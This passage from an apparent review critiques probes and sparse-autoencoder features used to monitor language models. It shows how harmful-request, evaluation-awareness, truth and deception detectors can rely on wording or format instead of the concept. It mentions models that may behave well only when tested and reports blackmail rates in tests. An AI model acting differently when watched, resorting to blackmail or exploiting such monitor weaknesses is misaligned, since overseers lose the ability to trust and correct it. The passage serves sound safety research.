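Here *x₁* to *xₙ* are the activations for the *n* tokens and *w* is the probe's list of weights. The probe scores each token separately and outputs the average score. Averaging the activations first and then scoring the result gives the same number. Like BagNet, this probe adds up separate pieces of evidence, so their order doesn't affect the output.

If a token's activations depended only on the token itself, the probe's average score for a text would depend only on its word counts. Suppose the probe gives "dog" a score of 1, "bites" 4 and "man" 1. Then "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" both average 2. This is roughly the case at the model's input, where each token starts as a fixed list of numbers called its *embedding*.

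In later layers, a token's activations also reflect the text before it. In "man bites dog", "dog" follows "man bites", so its score could rise to 7 and bring the average to 4. A probe that only averages token scores can therefore still respond to who bit whom. BagNet can't capture order this way because each of its features depends on only one small image patch.

This also affects how we read the token scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to make heatmaps that show which tokens contributed most. But a high score on the word "dog" doesn't mean that the word itself was responsible, because the model may have raised the score in response to something earlier in the sentence.

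Even an elaborate way of combining tokens doesn't show whether a probe tracks the concept or only summary statistics such as word counts, so we have to test each probe. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a probe that uses how pairs of activations vary together across tokens, which is close to a Gram matrix for text. This probe ignores the order of the activations, but the activations may already contain information about word order. A probe that reads only the last token could in principle use the meaning of the whole text, but it may pick up little more than which words occurred.

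In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested how well a probe could detect a concept from averaged embeddings. They had a language model write pairs of short texts from the same template, one expressing a concept such as ambition and the other not. In one pair, Jake aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah just needs her followers to see something. The probe, in effect a bag-of-words model, was right 87% of the time. The templates matched the sentences' structure but not their vocabulary.

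Averaging worked poorly on longer texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues also wrote stories of 32 sentences in which only two sentences expressed ambition. A probe on the latest token rose above its threshold at those sentences and fell again afterwards, but a probe on the average of all the tokens so far did not show this pattern. One high-scoring sentence may not raise the average above the threshold. For example, if ten sentences score −1 each and an eleventh of the same length scores 4, the average is about −0.55, still below a threshold of zero.

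They also retrained the probes with random labels, and accuracy dropped to about 50%. They took this as a sign that the original probes relied on a meaningful connection between activations and labels, not a superficial one. This control can't show that, because a probe that only counts words would also drop to about 50%, since words don't predict random labels either.

### Harmful requests and a word-count baseline

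Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes meant to detect harmful requests, using models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Each probe learned to separate one collection of harmless prompts from one collection of harmful requests, using the last token's activations in the last layer. Accuracy on new prompts from the same two collections was consistently above 98%.

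They then trained a much simpler classifier, *naive Bayes*, on the same text. It divides each word's frequency in the harmful training examples by its frequency in the harmless ones, then multiplies these ratios for the words in a new message. Suppose "how" is twice as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones, "lock" is five times as common, and "garden" is a quarter as common. A message containing each word once gets 2 × 5 × 0.25 = 2.5. If harmful and harmless messages are equally common, the classifier estimates odds of 2.5 to 1 that the message is harmful. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each word contributes separately, much as each token does in an averaging probe.

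Wang and colleagues also tried versions that count pairs or triples of neighbouring words, which capture a little word order. Naive Bayes was right between 84% and 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%.

The harmful and harmless collections differ so much in wording that a classifier can separate them using word counts alone, so the probes' 98% accuracy is weak evidence that they detect harm. This doesn't show that the probes count words, just as BagNet's accuracy on ImageNet didn't show that other networks work like BagNet. But a naive Bayes baseline takes seconds to train, so there's little excuse for reporting a probe's accuracy without one.

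### Harmful requests from other collections

Wang and colleagues next tested the probes on collections not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes detected between 0% and 43.4% of the harmful requests in two new collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. They still correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, a new harmless collection.

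The threshold may have been too high for the new data, which would explain part of this. AUROC would have shown this, but the study reports accuracy. However, the threshold can't easily explain the worst results. The probe trained on Llama 3.1 70B with ForbiddenQuestions flagged 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 5.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. If the threshold were merely too high, the probe should still have flagged harmful requests more often than harmless ones.

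Grammar may be part of the explanation. Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe that had learned to distinguish questions from instructions would do very well on its own data but pass nearly everything in AdvBench. Grammar can't be the full explanation, though, because Dolly contains many questions and the probes trained with ForbiddenQuestions still passed 89% to 95% of its prompts.

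### Harmless requests in the same form

To test the role of form directly, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the request's grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then asked GPT-4o to paraphrase these harmless requests so that they no longer followed the original pattern.

The probe on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on Alpaca and AdvBench, had an accuracy of 99.5% on the original data, 20.6% on the harmless requests in the same form, and 96.0% on those requests after GPT-4o had paraphrased them. Since the correct answer for these requests is "harmless", an accuracy of 20.6% means that the probe still flagged 79.4% of them as harmful. The table gives these three accuracies for each of the three models in this test.

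| Model | Accuracy on original data | Harmless requests flagged, original form | Harmless requests flagged, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

These requests are the text version of statistic-matched inputs. They have the form of harmful requests but ask for nothing harmful. Most of them still triggered the probes.

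The substitutions were sometimes strange, however. GPT-4o was instructed to use words that sound or look like the originals, with "lauder clothes" as an example replacement for "launder money". A model could well read "lauder" as a misspelling of "launder", so some of the supposedly harmless requests may still suggest harm. Paraphrasing would tend to remove such oddities, so the last two columns may differ in more than form.

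The design also has harmful requests in the usual form and harmless requests in both forms, but no harmful requests in a new form. The probes may miss these, as the invented burglary detector did, and the poor results on AdvBench and HarmBench suggest that they would miss many.

Alarming vocabulary, like form, can act as a proxy. Wang and colleagues also ran the probes on the safe part of XSTest, which consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of them.

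Changing the probe or the layer didn't solve the problem. A small neural network used as a probe on Gemma 3 4B also failed on the harmless requests in the same form, though it handled the paraphrased ones a little better than the standard probe (90.2% versus 82.7%). Probes trained with BeaverTailsEval on the middle layers of three models caught 32% to 46% of AdvBench, compared with 34% to 43% for the last layer.

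Yet when asked outright whether a prompt was safe, the models were between 96.5% and 100% accurate on two harmless and two harmful collections. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. This may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the models saw only the original prompts and could have relied on the same alarming words as the probes. A fair comparison would require asking the models about rewritten prompts such as "How to make a bread" as well.

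Even if the models passed, a probe might not find the answer in the activations for the request alone, because the model may work it out only when asked the question. A probe could instead read the activations after the question, but the monitor would then need an extra run of the model for each request.

### Recognising a test by its format

Some language models can tell when they are being tested, an ability that researchers call *evaluation awareness*. It is a problem for safety testing because a model might behave well only during tests. Several studies have looked for it by training probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user messages. But benchmark questions tend to have a fixed layout, often with a list of possible answers, while users write more freely, so a probe could succeed by recognising the layout.

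Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a design like the burglary table. The benchmark questions came from standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, and the user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For one mismatched cell, a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote user messages as benchmark questions. The other used the first lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning, as conversational test material.

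One probe was trained in the ordinary way, on only benchmark questions and unaltered user messages. The other was trained on all four kinds of prompt. Both use Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token, and the table shows how often each classified a prompt as an evaluation.

| Prompt | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First line of a MuTual dialogue | 0.0% | 100.0% |
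| User message | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User message rewritten as a benchmark question | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe's answers follow the format almost perfectly, and Devbunova ruled out length and formality as explanations. Benchmark questions originally had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for user messages, so she chose user messages that matched the benchmark questions in length. She also rewrote user messages in a formal academic tone without a benchmark layout, and the probe still classified about 0% of them as evaluations.

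In her first version of the rewrites, DeepSeek-V3 had mistakenly filled in answers to some of the questions, which made the probe look better than it was. The probe classified only 55% to 70% of those rewrites as evaluations, but 94% or 95% after she removed the answers.

It's less clear that the ordinary probe is wrong when it classifies the rewritten messages as evaluations. A reader may reasonably guess that a multiple-choice question with four options comes from a test, whoever first asked it. The probe is often right if the concept is "this text looks like a test", but if the concept is "someone is using this prompt to test the model", the text alone may not be enough to tell.

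### Training on all four combinations

The second probe's results suggest a simple solution, which is to train on *decorrelated* data, where format doesn't predict the label. Training then doesn't reward the probe for relying on format, and false alarms on the rewritten messages drop from 94.5% to 7.2%. This approach makes sense for any proxy we can name and vary.

But the test prompts for this probe came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise the sources. The MuTual result makes this fairly likely. The probe classified every first line of a MuTual dialogue as an evaluation, even though these lines, without the question that normally follows, usually contain nothing to suggest a test. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the reformatted user messages, so the probe may have learned to treat that model's style as a sign of a user.

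In effect, the training removed format as a shortcut but left others. Devbunova describes the MuTual lines as an approximation and doesn't claim that the probe detects evaluations in general. To find out whether it does, we would have to test it on benchmarks and user messages from sources not used in its training.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, came close to this test. They trained probes for ten Gemma models on different data and then applied them to Devbunova's prompts, so the probes couldn't have learned where those prompts came from. At the best layer of each model, AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75. That is some evidence of a signal beyond the format, but far weaker than the 7.2% suggests. These scores are also probably too high, because the best layer was chosen using the same prompts, and with 25 or more layers to choose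 from, one will often do well by luck. Averaged over all layers, AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.60.

The models' own answers were no better. When Nayan and colleagues asked models whether the prompts came from an evaluation, the best AUROC was 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on these prompts, which is about chance level. Asking the model therefore doesn't always avoid the problem of a probe relying on format, because the model may rely on format too.

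Another of their experiments seems to show the opposite, but it tested only whether a probe can ignore irrelevant additions to a prompt. The probe, on Gemma 2 9B, kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts, even though the rewrites reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the internal signal doesn't depend on surface form. But the rewrites added a fixed passage before or after the prompt, such as a statement that the AI was undergoing testing, so any difference in wording between the two kinds of prompt remained. Testing whether the probe depends on wording would require giving each kind of prompt the wording of the other.

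### Pairs that differ in a few words

Another way to keep format out of the training data is to use pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 such pairs. In each pair, they told the model in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The probe's weights are the average difference in activations between the two prompts.

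The pairs have the same format, so the probe can't learn the layout of benchmarks from them. It still separated real user messages from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models. At some other layers it did worse than chance.

In the training pairs, every example of being tested explicitly mentions an evaluator, so the probe may partly detect talk about evaluation. If it also works on benchmark questions that mention no evaluator, it must be detecting something else too. But that could be the questions' format or subject, which also differ from those of user messages. Even with careful training pairs, we can't tell whether the probe detects the concept or its proxies if the two still go together in the test set.

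The choice of token also matters. In Nemotron 49B, a probe on the last token did well only in the earliest layers and was close to guessing after that. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the scores over all tokens, the probe also separated the two kinds of prompt in the middle layers. Someone who had tested only the last token would have concluded that those layers lacked this information.

### Requests with misleading wording

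Probes don't always do this badly. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what a language model would need to carry out a request, using three yes-or-no properties: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world, as booking a flight would.

The test included 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer for one of the properties. One request mentions a report titled "Current Stock", gives the number of cables listed in the report, and then asks for that number. The title suggests the model has to look up live data, but the answer is in the request.

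The team compared the probes with three classifiers that use only the text: one based on word counts, one that also counts short strings of letters, and one based on *sentence embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a separate neural network produces, one for each request. A prediction counts as correct only if it gets all three properties right, so random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

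| | Main test | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5% to 94.8% | 58.2% to 62.3% |
| Text-only classifiers | 83.3% to 86.0% | 35.9% to 38.6% |

On the misleading requests, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 19.55 to 23.64 percentage points, compared with about 7 to 9 points on the main test. The activations therefore contain information about these properties that the text-only classifiers miss, and this is clearest when the usual words suggest the wrong label.

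The probes still lost about a third of their accuracy on the misleading requests, so they seem to use the usual words too. The loss varied by probe. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for changes in the world was right on 97% of the requests designed to mislead it, while the probes for outside information and for processing were right on 73% and 67% of theirs.

The definition may help explain the difference. Choo and colleagues label a request as changing the world based strictly on its verbs, so "find a hotel" doesn't count even if the user plainly intends to book one. The choice of verb is therefore a large part of this concept, and a probe that relies on verbs is working as intended. Harm depends less on the verb, because the same verb can appear in a dangerous request and in a question about Python.

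The training data probably also helped. Half of the training requests came from sets of eight that shared a setting, with one request for each combination of the three properties, so the subject of these requests didn't predict the answer. In Wang and colleagues' data, the subject could predict the answer, because all the harmful prompts came from one collection and all the harmless ones from another. Choo and colleagues didn't train a second set of probes without the matched requests, so we can't tell how much these requests contributed to the improvement.

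The models themselves did worse than the probes at classifying the requests in the main test. When prompted with four examples, they got all three properties right 54% to 69% of the time.

### Truth probes and negation

Researchers have also trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann found that published truth probes did badly on negated sentences when their training data had none. The four statements below show how this could happen.

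| Statement | True? | Familiar pairing? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is the capital of Spain | No | No |
| Paris is not the capital of France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not the capital of Spain | Yes | No |

If the training data contain only statements like the first two, a probe can succeed by detecting whether the city and the country belong together. It would then get the last two wrong every time. This is one possible proxy, and the real probes didn't fail so completely, but any proxy that ignores the word "not" would have the same problem.

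A probe can fail like this for two reasons. The activations may distinguish true from false negated statements in a way the probe didn't learn, in which case the probe is poor. Or the activations may not distinguish them, in which case the model's representation is poor and no probe at that layer would work. Training on affirmative statements and testing on negated ones doesn't show which reason applies.

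Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on the reworded statements. If a new probe works where the old one failed, the fault was in the old probe and not in the model's representation. With new probes, true and false negated statements were about as easy to separate as the original statements, so the researchers concluded that the failure on negation comes from the trained probe.

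This claim is slightly too strong, because a probe trained only on negated statements can still rely on the familiar pairing and reverse its answer, so that "Paris" with "France" counts as false. It would classify both negated statements in the table correctly without detecting truth. The result shows that the activations retain useful information after negation. Showing that they represent truth would require a single probe to classify all four statements correctly, with affirmative and negated statements in both the training and test sets.

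### Typos, unusual word order and translations

Haller and colleagues also changed the statements in ways that should preserve their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They trained over 2,000 probes across ten models and four collections of statements.

To measure how unusual the altered text was, they used *perplexity*. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and

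perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

where *p* is the probability of each token. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Text unlike anything in the model's training data tends to have a high perplexity.

On simple statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, even though each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of altered text. The pattern was similar for most models, and the decline was just as steep on questions that Llama 3.1 8B normally answered correctly. Using a larger model did not prevent the decline, which was among the sharpest for Llama 3.1 70B.

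Translation was an exception to the link between perplexity and probe failure. It lowered AUROC considerably without measurably raising perplexity, so perplexity does not fully predict when a truth probe will fail.

Haller and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of poor representations, and retraining makes their case much stronger than an ordinary test on new data would. But other explanations are possible. They chose the layer that worked best on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, for which the information could be in a different layer. Spelling or machine translation errors may also have changed the meaning of some statements or made them hard for anyone to judge, and the paper doesn't test how well people judge them. And a probe that fails gives only a lower limit on what the activations contain, since another probe, or the same one with more examples,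 might succeed.

Gemma 3's probes hardly declined at all, and the linear probes' rate of decline was 0.00 on several collections. This could be because its representations are robust or because the probes never learned to separate the statements, since a probe that is no better than guessing can't get any worse. A decline is therefore only informative alongside the starting AUROC. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes because its starting AUROC was only 0.59.

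### Finding out which one is at fault

Whether the probe or the representation is poor determines what to do next, because better training examples can fix a poor probe but can't add missing information to a layer.

For a probe that flags "How to make a bread", we could retrain on harmful and harmless requests in both forms, then test on all four combinations using collections the probe has never seen. If accuracy on the new collections rises from 55% to, say, 90%, the activations contained the information and the original probe failed to use it. If accuracy stays at 55%, we could train and test a probe within the new collections, again with harm and form independent of each other. If that works, the layer does distinguish harmful requests, but in a way that varies between collections, so the monitor would need more varied training data. If that fails too, and other layers and token positions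 do no better, the activations probably don't contain the distinction in a form that a simple probe can read. The monitor would then need another method, such as asking a model directly, and that method would need the same four-way test.

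## Testing sparse autoencoder features by inserting words

A probe can learn a proxy because the proxy correlates with its training labels. A sparse autoencoder trains without labels, but researchers still have to decide which of its thousands of features stands for a concept. They often do this by comparing texts with and without the concept. If the proxy also differs between those texts, they may pick a feature that tracks the proxy instead.

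### Training a sparse autoencoder

To rebuild the activations *x* for one token, a sparse autoencoder gives each feature a strength *f₁*, *f₂* and so on, none of them negative. It then adds up the features' directions *d₁*, *d₂* and so on, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

If every direction has length 1, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The second, the *sparsity penalty*, increases the loss when features are active, so most of them stay at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

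Neither term in a sparse autoencoder's training loss, the reconstruction error or the sparsity penalty, refers to meaning. If a feature for the word "wait" reduces the total loss more than a feature for changing one's mind, training will favour the feature for the word. The feature's label may not reveal this, because it is usually based on the texts that activate the feature most, and those texts may well contain both the word and a change of mind.

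### Choosing candidate features for reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, often using phrases like "wait" and "let me". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that seem to detect reasoning respond only to such phrases.

They set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must respond reliably to text that involves reasoning, and much less to other text. It must not respond to other text just because that text contains typical reasoning phrases. And it must still respond when the text is reworded but the reasoning stays the same.

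To find candidates, they took 1,000 extracts of reasoning and 1,000 of ordinary web text, each cut to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in every extract. They ranked the features by *Cohen's d*, the difference between a feature's average on reasoning and its average on web text, divided by the typical spread of those activations. If the averages are 6 and 4 and the spread is 2.5, *d* is 0.8. They kept the 100 features with the highest *d*.

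They repeated this for 22 configurations, which differed in model, layer, collection of reasoning texts or ranking method. One collection contained hard mathematics problems and the other general questions. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for both collections. A feature for reasoning in general should appear on both lists, so most of the candidates were at best features for a particular kind of reasoning.

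### Inserting typical words

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight methods, including putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, and inserting two short phrases. They compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature by its largest *d* across the eight methods. The table shows what share of the candidates responded.

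| Configurations | Any effect (*d* of at least 0.2) | Large effect (*d* of at least 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison: Gemma 3 and a DeepSeek model (14) | 45% to 90% | 23% to 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2) | 67% to 83% | 26% to 37% |
| Gemma 2 (4) | 43% to 56% | 1% to 8% |
| Gemma 3 4B with other ranking methods (2) | 95% to 96% | 59% to 65% |

The range across all 22 configurations is 43% to 96%. The paper's stated overall range of 45% to 90% fits only the main comparison.

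With 500 texts in each group, a feature that does not respond to the inserted words would score above 0.2 by chance less than 1% of the time, even when the best of eight results is taken. The bigger problem is that 0.2 is a small effect. If activations follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.56 for telling altered texts from unaltered ones, compared with 0.71 for a *d* of 0.8. The large effects are therefore much better evidence that words alone can trigger a feature, but they were rare in the Gemma 2 models.

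In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the candidate features' average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 on ordinary text with the words inserted, and 558 on reasoning text. By these averages, the words account for 94% of the difference between ordinary and reasoning text. But a few features with huge activations dominate them. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by this measure the words account for only 36%.

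The unaltered texts are not an ideal comparison either, because any stray words make a text odd. Inserting the same number of unrelated words would show how much of the effect comes from this oddness. The 64-token extracts also leave little room for someone to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, so they favour features that respond to a phrase over features that depend on a longer argument.

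### Searching for counterexamples

Some candidate features barely responded to the inserted words. For each configuration, Ma and colleagues gave another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, up to 20 of these features, along with the texts and tokens that most activated each one. Gemini guessed what each feature detected, then wrote counterexamples, including both texts without reasoning that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that should not.

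A text without reasoning counted as a success if it reached half the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a success if it stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round and stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds. It then judged whether the feature met the criteria.

None of the 248 features examined in the main comparison did, nor did any of the 126 in the other configurations. One feature responded to sentences that begin with a purpose and continue with "first" and "need to", including directions for hikers crossing a mountain pass. Another responded to first-person plans containing words like "effectively" and "thoroughly", including one to stock a break room with coffee.

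A search like this can find faults even in a fairly good detector. A feature that handled 90% of the candidates correctly would still make about five errors of each kind in ten rounds. But among the 153 features for which the paper reports the number of rounds, 75% needed no more than two, so at least three of the first ten candidates of each kind succeeded. These features are evidently easy to fool, although we can't infer from this how often they would be wrong on ordinary text.

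Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One feature responded strongly to a worked multiplication of 63 by 400 but did not respond to a paraphrase, which Gemini counted as a miss. The paraphrase contained only general advice about powers of ten and other shortcuts, without the calculation. The same feature responded to a first-person plan for packing fragile china. Gemini counted this as text without reasoning, but planning how to pack china is arguably reasoning. People should check a sample of such texts before anyone relies on the exact count.

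A feature that responds to both a cue and the concept can also fail the criteria. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 when "wait" introduces a real change of plan, 6 when "wait" appears in "please wait here", and 0 when someone changes plan without using the word. This feature fails the second and third criteria, but it partly tracks changes of plan, because its activation rises from 6 to 10 while the word stays the same. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out such mixed features. They also haven't ruled out that a model spreads information about reasoning over many features, which a probe could combine.

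They also amplified three of the candidates in Gemma 3 12B, but none of them improved its accuracy on two hard benchmarks. On one, a four-option multiple-choice science test, accuracy fell from 37.9% to as low as 13.6%. That is worse than guessing, so the amplification probably disrupted the model's output in general, and we can learn little from it about what the features represent.

### Why a sparsity penalty could favour a cue

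Ma and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty itself makes cues attractive. They model the activations for a piece of reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here *v₁* is a direction shared by all reasoning text, such as one for the word "wait", and *a* is its strength. The random part *g*, with strength *b*, represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It has a typical length of 1 and is spread over *k* − 1 other directions.

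Suppose *a* and *b* are both 3, and the varying part is spread evenly over 100 directions. Its size in each direction is then 0.3, because 100 × 0.3² = 3². Let the autoencoder have one feature for each direction, and let λ be 1. If the true size in a direction is *c* and the feature's strength is *z*, the cost is

(c − z)² + z

For the cue, *c* is 3. Leaving it out gives a loss of 9, while the best strength, 2.5, gives a loss of only 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. For each of the other directions, *c* is 0.3. Leaving it out gives a loss of 0.09, and including it at full strength gives 0.3, so the best strength is zero. In general, the penalty shrinks every size by λ/2 and removes anything smaller than that. The autoencoder therefore keeps most of the cue and drops all of the varying part, even though the two were equally large.

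When the sizes vary at random, a few will be large enough to survive. Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving share of the varying part's squared length is, on average, at most

2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. With the numbers above, the limit is 12% for 100 directions and about 0.1% for 400. They prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using a penalty.

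But the mathematics doesn't require *v₁* to stand for a word. If a language model had one stable direction for reasoning itself, the penalty would favour that direction just as much. The assumption that everything except the cue varies from text to text rules this out, but it comes close to assuming the answer to the question at issue. Ma and colleagues present the argument only as motivation for their experiments, which seems right.

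Sparse autoencoders show a related bias towards common features in artificial data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types on activations built from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and almost all of those were among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%. Yet each type accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the rarer concepts.

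If the training objective is at fault, a different one should help. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They then tested for *backtracking*, where a writer abandons one approach and tries another, using texts without the usual cue words. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct the averages detected 66% of cases. An ordinary one detected less than 5%, as did one based on *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which encourages some features to stay similar from one token to the next. The activations therefore contained usable information about backtracking that the token-level features mostly missed. Some of that information could still come from other vocabulary, since people who change course also use words like "return" and "another".

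### Features that respond across languages, images and code

Other features respond to more than particular words. Templeton and colleagues found a Golden Gate Bridge feature that responded strongly to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Greek, Russian and several other languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

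This rules out a feature that depends on English spelling. But a translation keeps a sentence's topic as well as its meaning, and each of these sentences names the bridge, so the feature could be responding to any mention of it. That is fine for a bridge detector, but a deception feature that responded to any mention of deception would be much less useful.

The tests on computer code are more informative because they change the concept and keep the words nearly fixed. One feature responded when a program misspelled a variable as "rihgt" but not when the same misspelling appeared in an English sentence. It also responded to other errors, such as division by zero. A second feature responded to the name of a function, "bar", when the function added two numbers but not when it multiplied them. In the hardest case, "bar" only called another function, and the feature responded if that function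 added but not if it multiplied. Word counts can't easily explain this difference, because both versions of the program contained the same addition and multiplication functions.

Templeton and colleagues chose these examples from millions of features, so the examples show that abstract features exist but not that they are typical. They also found it hard to measure how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present, partly because an unbiased sample of texts about a concept is difficult to generate.

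Translation is one way to measure this. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, which has both a Latin and a Cyrillic alphabet. For each pair of texts, Karne divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. This overlap averaged 0.39 between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

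Karne then took features with labels describing content, such as "political leaders", that were active on both the English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. In a late layer of Gemma 3 27B, these features missed 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. The two Serbian versions match letter for letter, so the difference between their miss rates can't come from meaning. Another feature may respond instead, but a monitor that reads only the labelled feature would still miss the sentence.

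### Emotions without emotion words

Removing the obvious words is another common way to test for abstraction. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion or using direct synonyms. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for the other emotions. The resulting directions aren't sparse autoencoder features, but they too could be tracking wording rather than the emotion.

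Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested whether this control rules out vocabulary as an explanation. He represented each story by the average of its *static word vectors*, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. These averages still separated stories about one emotion from stories about the others, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Stories about grief can evidently share a lot of vocabulary even if the word "grief" never appears in them.

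The original stories weren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that a smaller model had written from the same instructions. These stories covered only 12 emotions. His result shows that the control is too weak, but not that Claude's emotion directions depend only on vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues also reported that these directions affect Claude's behaviour, including how often it resorts to blackmail in tests, a claim that can't be tested with word vectors.

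The same caution applies to *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a set of short clinical scenes that convey emotions without emotion words. Across six language models, classifiers detected whether a scene was emotional with an AUROC of 1.000, and removing emotion words lowered accuracy at telling eight emotions apart by only 1% to 7%. The classifiers clearly don't need emotion words, but they could still use words for the situations in which people feel those emotions.

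### Autoencoders trained on random models

A language model with random weights has learned nothing about reasoning or emotions, so it makes a useful control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained Pythia language models and on versions with randomised weights. Another language model labelled each feature, then used the label to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, the labels often scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained ones.

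Even a random model gives each token a fixed embedding, so an autoencoder can find features for individual tokens, and these features are easy to label. When Heap and colleagues instead gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, the labels scored close to chance.

Features from the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while features from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also reports little similarity between the features of random and trained models. A good label score is therefore weak evidence that a feature tracks an abstract concept, but this doesn't mean that trained models have only word features.

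Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They kept some of its parts at or near their random starting values during training, and its labels still scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. But in one version, each feature's direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Up to 36% of the direction's squared length could therefore come from training, so features in that version could still have learned a good deal.

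## Testing lie and deception detectors

Deception is harder to label than a harmful request, because the same sentence can be a lie, a joke, a line in a play or an honest mistake. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained two well-known deception probes on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers have since tested these probes on false sentences that deceive nobody.

### Two probes trained on deception to order

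For one probe, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instructed the model to be honest or deceptive and gave it factual statements. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that they trained the probe on the activations at every token of a statement except the last five. Without those tokens, a statement could still end truthfully or falsely, so the remaining words don't reveal the label. But the instruction does, because every deceptive example follows an instruction to deceive.

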